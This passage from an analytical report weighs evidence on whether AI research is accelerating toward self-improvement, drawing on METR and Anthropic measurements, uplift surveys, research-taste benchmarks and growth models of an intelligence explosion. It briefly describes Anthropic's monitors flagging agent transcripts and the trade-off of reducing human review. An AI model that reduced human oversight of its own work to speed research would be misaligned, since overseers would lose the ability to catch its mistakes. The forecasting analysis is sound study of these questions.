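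After a year, the three results are within 40% of one another, and the company with continual acceleration has the lowest. METR's margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction, so METR could not tell the results apart. Even the gap after two years is smaller than the margin of error for Opus 4.6. After two and a half years, the continually accelerating company's models can do tasks that would take a person nine years, and its curve would reach infinity in month 34 if nothing interrupted it. Clear proof of continual acceleration may therefore come only shortly before the consequences.

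A total can also appear to accelerate even when the growth rate of each part is steady. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found this pattern in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the overall growth rate rose towards Anthropic's. The overall rate would stop rising once Anthropic made up nearly all of the total, unless Anthropic began to grow faster.

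### What has changed since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

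Two straight lines described the data best overall, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers began to release reasoning models in 2024, and their line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. This looks like a single speed-up from a better method, the second of the three patterns. However, several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data about as well. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, Epoch found no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

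Growth may have sped up a second time since then. In 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error of 1.3 to 3 times. Reasoning models arrived during the earlier period, so they cannot easily explain all of the difference.

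Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fitted them quite well. The case for some acceleration is good, but the size of the acceleration depends on a few models and on where the analyst draws the lines.

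Even a real doubling of the pace would leave open the main question about takeoff, which is whether progress would keep accelerating once AI can do all AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the doubling as strong evidence that AI will soon reach that point, since models have less far to go than he had thought and are getting there faster. He considers it weaker evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterward.

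### How well have people predicted this?

AI 2027 made unusually specific predictions, and at first AI progress fell short of them. Commenters replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compared the scenario with results from the summer of 2025. The scenario implied that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by then, but the best score was about 75%. On its accelerating curve, models would also complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5 achieved that success rate only on 25-minute tasks, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 achieved it on tasks of little more than an hour.

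The scenario has looked more accurate since. An Anthropic model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench in the spring of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate of a doubled pace is several months ahead of AI 2027's timetable. The scenario still looks far too optimistic about AI's abilities on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the task lengths it implies are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google find in their own internal use. So Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the benchmark results too early, though research may have sped up sooner than they expected. Their most important prediction, of an intelligence explosion during 2027, remains untested.

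Forecasters as a group have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting events) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical expert answered 2030, and the typical superforecaster 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025.

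Specialists who follow the measurements have made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought this was much too low. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, when the best model's horizon was little more than two hours. Past underestimates are a reason to give fast progress more weight, but they do not show that every forecast of fast progress is right.

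Few people have estimated the probability that AI progress will accelerate. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Those figures now look low, because METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already a doubling. They could still be reasonable if the recent speed-up came from a few improvements that developers cannot repeat, or if other companies have not matched it.

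In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He argues that most AI research is methodical engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system, see what breaks and repair it. Models have become very good at such work. On one Anthropic test, which asks a model to make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

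Clark's forecast depends on how much of AI research is like this. Models did less well when they had to improve other language models, achieving only about half the gain that human developers had. The results of METR's judgement tasks in November are another reason for doubt. Clark also concedes that research on the most advanced models may be harder to automate because they are so expensive to build. His prediction could also come true without a fast takeoff, if AI took over all the research but further improvements then became too hard to find.

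Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who see more of the latest systems but also have more reason to believe in their own work.

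These interviews show the range of arguments better than the balance of opinion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited many of the 25 participants through papers on self-improving AI or personal contacts, which probably favoured those who already took the idea seriously. Four participants described a path from the one- or two-hour tasks AI could then manage to research projects of 40 hours or more. Little more than a year later, models could complete week-long tasks on METR's test, though these were still tidier than most research. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the models most useful for research to themselves. If they do, public scores will lag behind the systems that matter most for a takeoff, and an acceleration could be well under way before it appears in those scores.

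## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

AI clearly helps people do AI research, but nobody has measured the overall effect well. Technical workers typically say AI makes their work up to twice as valuable, and Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026 that it quadrupled their output. In tests, the best AI now designs some small experiments more efficiently than experts do, but AI agents added little on a problem that people had already optimised for nearly two years. Research also needs computing power and human judgement, so total research output rises by less than output per researcher.

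Uplift is how much more people get done with AI than without it. Estimates vary partly because some people measure the gain in speed and others measure the gain in value. If AI lets a researcher build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, that task goes much faster, but the project gains little if the chart hardly matters to it.

### The 2025 trial

The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up work is a randomised trial. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on large open-source projects they already knew. They chose 246 real tasks, according to the blogger Dubach, and METR randomly allowed AI on some and forbade it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Predictions beforehand had ranged from a 24% to a 40% speed-up, and even afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made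 them 20% faster, according to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*.

AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured still matters, because most newer estimates of how much AI speeds up work rely on people's beliefs.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones, METR (2026) reported in February. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers the results unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do by hand, and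 one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others from taking part. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it had become more useful, but those in the first trial had also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

### What technical workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. METR asked in three ways how AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what they would have produced without AI, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. On one of the value questions, the typical respondent put the effect at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

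The sample was not representative. METR recruited people through the code-sharing site GitHub, university directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

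METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the time that seven METR staff actually spent. The researcher who did the analysis thinks the true speedup is substantially lower, because people give AI the tasks it does best and would not have done some of them without it.

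Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) includes a poll of 130 employees from across the company's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the less valuable extra work. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about such estimates. METR (2026) describes a much smaller survey in which four of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the software around it.

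### Anthropic's records

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Writing code is also only one part of research.

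One of Anthropic's examples shows why such counts can mislead. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without AI, so it did not save the company four years of labour that it would otherwise have paid for.

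Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of the whole research process AI carries out. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three figures that companies could publish so that outsiders can follow the pace of AI development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

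The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude researched how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but none of it was fully autonomous.

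The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect many tasks moving from just below the measure's threshold to just above it. Claude also graded its own contribution, using documents that may not show how much people had to correct. Tasks that AI leads may not get done much faster, since a person may still need days to decide whether to trust the result. Outsiders have been wary of Anthropic's account for other reasons. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw in the June report "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

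### AI working on its own

Tests in which AI does the research itself don't rely on people's estimates of how much it helped them. The most dramatic result is the 52-fold speed-up of a small training program that Jack Clark cited. Anthropic warns against expecting the same gain in real training runs, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the original program was. The test does show rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

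Anthropic also gave Claude agents a more open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers defined a gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people recovered roughly 23% of that gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

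The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working ordinary weeks would have had about 80. The agents' compute cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 an hour, so a company could still find them worth using. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the resulting method, which scored very well on a small version of the problem, did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

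Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using past sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments at which the researchers had taken a wrong turn, gave various models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A copy of Claude that was shown how the session ended then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

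These percentages are useful for comparing models with each other, but they greatly overstate how well models do against people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when a person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat the person's only about 20% of the time. A model with this record could give a stuck researcher a helpful second opinion and still be a poor replacement for that researcher.

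### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison with experts. It tests how well AI designs experiments and learns from their results, separately from how well it programs. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed AI programmer writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. The model then chooses another experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include selecting training data and training small language models.

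Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same AI programmer. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt was used for comparison. A model's "compute multiplier" is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to matching 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

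The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts' results, has not accelerated and has doubled about every 15 months since 2023. The two can grow at different rates because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out, so a model whose final result is only slightly better may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5 therefore reaches a given standard much faster than the experts, but its final results are not better by the same factor.

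TasteVal gives the models an exact and immediate score, an advantage they would lack in most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts in the comparison had known the rule. The models also had a weakness in interpreting results. The people behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

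Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for new ideas by having a model compare 540 of the AI submissions with the published literature. None contained an entirely new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either, so the result shows that the test rewards skilful use of known methods, not that people are more original under these conditions. Newer models do depart further from existing methods, and substantial changes to existing components were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

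TasteVal doesn't cover the choice of which problem to study, which is harder to test because experts often disagree about it. Anthropic researchers built a separate benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with its preferred answers only 77% of the time.

### The low-hanging fruit

Even if AI can find improvements cheaply, a company might not be able to get as much progress as it likes by running more copies. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026), explains why by comparing an AI agent to a short robot in an orchard. The robot quickly and cheaply picks the low apples, including some that people have missed, but it cannot reach the high ones, so a second robot of the same height finds little left to pick.

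In the model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

share remaining = λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

Here λ is the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, and h and a are the search effort of humans and agents, adjusted for how quickly each finds improvements. Human effort reduces both terms, while agent effort reduces only the first. If 40% of improvements are within reach and each week of agent work finds nine-tenths of the reachable ones that remain, then with no human effort the first week yields 36% of all possible improvements and the second yields 3.6%. The other 60% remain unfound however long the agent continues.

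A more capable model can take on longer research tasks, so its release produces another jump in the speed of research. If companies release such models often enough, the jumps may blend into what looks like steady acceleration. Whether the improvements would also get larger with each generation depends on how many easy ones are left.

One way to check this is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. From May 2024 to early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to about 1.4 minutes. METR (2026) noted in April that AI agents were credited in four recent records. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of the agents' contributions, which cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9% by making existing operations more efficient. Muon, a training method that people devised during the contest, cut it by 21%, and companies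 have since used it to train much larger models.

In July, METR used the same contest to introduce an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as an AI agent. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with two frequent contributors and a language model's ratings of past contributions. It then ran six agents at high budgets, counting the cost of both the models and their experiments.

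The agents' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. At METR's estimate of human costs, even the best agent lost its advantage after an improvement of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR judged these improvements small relative to what people had already spent on the problem. METR tested only agents working alone, so the results do not rule out a much larger gain for people who use agents well.

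These results are consistent with TasteVal, where Opus 4.8, one of the two best agents in METR's test, had a multiplier of 0.84, somewhat below the best experts. The Decoder points out that METR's paper does not include the stronger models that came out soon afterwards, such as Opus 5. Repeating the test with current models would show whether they can make harder discoveries or only make the easy ones faster. The apple-picking model also leaves out the help AI gives human researchers and the new opportunities for agents that each human discovery may create.

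### Human attention as the bottleneck

As AI does more of the work, the part left to people limits how fast a project can go. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 80% of a project instantly, while people take as long as before to do the other 20%. Even then, the whole project goes only five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, people would have to do their part in half the time or hand half of it to AI.

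Anthropic already has this problem. Its engineers can produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and its staff have many more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Claude now checks proposed code changes for faults first. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chatbot service, which is useful but not enough to rely on alone.

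Supervising agents also takes people's attention. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of completed agent work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to staff. Anthropic could reduce the bottleneck further by letting AI make more decisions, but it would have to accept that some mistakes would go unnoticed until later.

Anthropic argues that research would speed up considerably even if Claude never developed good judgement, because each researcher could direct far more work. This is plausible as long as directing the work takes little time. If twice as many experiments require twice as many careful decisions about what the results mean, researchers' time will limit the speedup.

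### From more labour to more research

Even a reliable figure for uplift would not be a figure for research progress, because AI research uses compute as well as labour. A standard simple formula for combining the two is

research output = labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

The exponents are elasticities, so with an exponent of one-third for labour, 1% more labour produces about a third of a percent more research. With compute fixed, quadrupling every researcher's output multiplies total research output by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. The table applies the same calculation to the estimates above.

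| Estimate | Labour output | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| METR survey, highest median for value | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic staff poll | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic code per engineer, if code stood for all labour | 8 times | 2 times |

The one-third share is an assumption, and a larger share would make uplift matter more. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute; if researchers have to wait for chips, the gain is smaller. But AI that chooses better experiments gets more research out of the same chips. If TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 applied to all of a company's experiments, it would multiply research output by about 1.7, slightly more than a fourfold rise in labour would. Nobody has shown that it applies to experiments that use thousands of chips.

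The calculation makes the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic harder to attribute to uplift alone. If labour has a one-third share and compute is fixed, labour output would have had to rise eightfold to double research output, and the staff poll suggests a smaller rise. More compute, better experiments or a few unusually successful ideas may have contributed. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. In a July note, METR researchers said that the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress was the most uncertain part of their model, and that AI companies could release more data to help estimate it.

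## When would AI research done by AI keep accelerating by itself?

If AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep accelerating only when each improvement added more research ability than the next improvement required. The history of software suggests that this is possible but borderline, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out either result. People still do much of the research today, and the current feedback from AI into AI research is probably too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

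### A model of self-improving research

Economists often describe how research turns into progress with an equation from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In the simplest version, A is software efficiency, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful work. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

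The exponent λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once, since some of them will try the same things. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The other exponent contains β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time A doubles, the same research effort produces a percentage growth rate about 30% lower than before. Dividing both sides by A gives that growth rate:

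growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If R stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. AI companies have so far avoided this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Once AI does all the research, however, better software also increases R. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. They can estimate r from past data because it equals the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If a field's software efficiency doubled three times while its cumulative research effort doubled twice, r was about 1.5.

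Suppose the first doubling of A after full automation takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings improve A roughly a thousandfold.

| λ − β | r, if λ is 0.6 | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.86 | 7.5 months | 56 months |
| 0 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
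| 0.4 | 3 | 10 days | 15 months |

When r is 1.2, progress explodes in the mathematical sense, and the curve would reach infinity after about five years. The thousandfold improvement still takes two and a half years, only ten months less than under steady growth. After the first year A has risen about ninefold, compared with sevenfold when r is 0.86 and progress is already slowing. An r above 1 therefore does not imply a takeoff within months. The timing also depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes, which r does not determine.

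Progress can also be very fast without an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example where r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

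Many sceptics expect β to be large. François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made this case in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, because it produces better tools for doing science. Yet fields such as medicine and mathematics, he wrote, had advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists and the power of their computers grew exponentially.

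The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the work as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

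AI research has also used up some easy one-time gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

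The essay *Lossy self-improvement* focuses more on friction inside the research process. It argues that as a company applies more agents and compute to a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated, so progress will look more linear than exponential. This is an argument for a low λ in the equation.

But ideas can also get harder to find during an explosion, as long as β is smaller than λ. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the second takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and just over 1 month, and the curve would reach infinity after eight months. In both cases each doubling needs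 more papers than the last, but progress fades only if the number of papers more than doubles each time, because the number of AIs writing them doubles.

Ideas for improving chips became much harder to find, but r was still well above 1. Over about four decades, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings in transistors. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for the price of computing, which halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times per doubling. This progress did not cause an explosion because better chips did not replace the people who designed them.

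Mathematics no longer supports Chollet's argument. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel expects the same to happen in AI research, where persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields also help, and where developers can check many of the results. The progress in mathematics is good evidence that automation can quickly produce many discoveries that people have missed, but it is weaker evidence about β, since a burst of results could also come from AI solving the easier problems first.

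### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson draw mainly on studies by Epoch, which compared improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers in each field. The central estimates of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how much AI learns from a given amount of data in simulated environments, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The range for image recognition, which they consider the most relevant of these fields, was 0.8 to 2.4.

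These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as new abilities and improvements after a model's main training run. Allowing for them, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with no new chips, because software researchers in the past had ever more computing power for experiments. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much past progress came from more chips rather than more researchers.

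Davidson and Thomas Houlden worked through the adjustments in more detail in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started with the measured value for image recognition and reached a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Measured value for training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
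| Developers improve models further after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger computers no longer open up new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate is above 1 only because the upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out, and both depend partly on judgement. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the correct factor is 1.7, the final estimate drops to about 1.0. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 60%.

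### How fast and how far?

In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but software progress speeds up by much less, because the researchers duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate an immediate speed-up of two to 32 times, with a median of eight. They rely partly on a survey of only five AI researchers, whose direct answers implied a speed-up of about ten times.

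At Davidson and Houlden's central values, software first doubles in about 11 days, and the second doubling is only about 3% shorter. Nearly all the speed therefore comes from replacing the researchers, not from the acceleration that follows. If the eightfold pace held for a year, software would make eight years' progress. They assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and better or more plentiful chips the other half, so eight years of software progress equals about four years of total progress.

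In their simulations, AI has about a 60% chance of making at least three years' progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of making at least ten years' progress. The chances of making the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%. They advise against trusting the exact numbers, and think a pace of 30 years' progress per year would require a major change in how AI works. By a rough calculation, their model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the central scenario of AI 2027.

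The explosion ends in these simulations because r falls as software approaches its limits, and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. Davidson and Houlden place the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. They estimate how much less efficiently such an AI would learn than a person does, then how far a machine could surpass human learning, for example with more data and better teaching material. They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty". Eth and Davidson argue that there is probably a lot of room for improvement, since humans were just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and there is little reason to think they are close to the limit of intelligence.

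The simulations allow no growth in compute, which is cautious because companies would probably keep adding chips. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to check whether a new system is safe or legal, which is generous. Weaker AI may also find many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. The broad conclusion about three and ten years of progress stays the same in a second version of the model that allows for this.

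The basic equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas a company usually has to train a new model before it can benefit fully from better methods. Eth and Davidson reply that better methods can shorten the training. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Ord shows that how explosive growth can be depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to complete one cycle of the loop. AI capabilities could approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly shrank towards zero.

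Progress could still accelerate if the time between AI generations stayed fixed. If a company released a new model every three months, and each release multiplied ability by a larger factor than the one before, ability would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date. Long training runs therefore limit how fast an explosion can happen, but they don't necessarily prevent one.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

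The studies by Forethought estimate what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's AI already improves research enough for the process to sustain itself. Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the past relationship between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which a tenfold increase in compute added about 15 points. Gaining one point therefore requires algorithms about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort. So a one-point improvement, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus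 4.8, must make research at least 15% more productive for the next point to arrive as quickly as the last.

The observed gain is smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave programmers no clear benefit then, and they use the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's staff poll as the later figure. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to average 15% a point.

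Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses their model and finds a much larger shortfall, estimating that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. The gap can be this large because uplift applies only to people's work. With labour's share at one-third, as before, a fourfold uplift raises research output only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point, a fifth of the threshold. If the true uplift is twofold, the gain is about 1.5% a point, a tenth of the threshold.

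These figures are averages since early 2025, and the most recent gains may be larger. If uplift doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four points would have raised labour productivity by about 19%, but research output by only about 6%, assuming a one-third labour share. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

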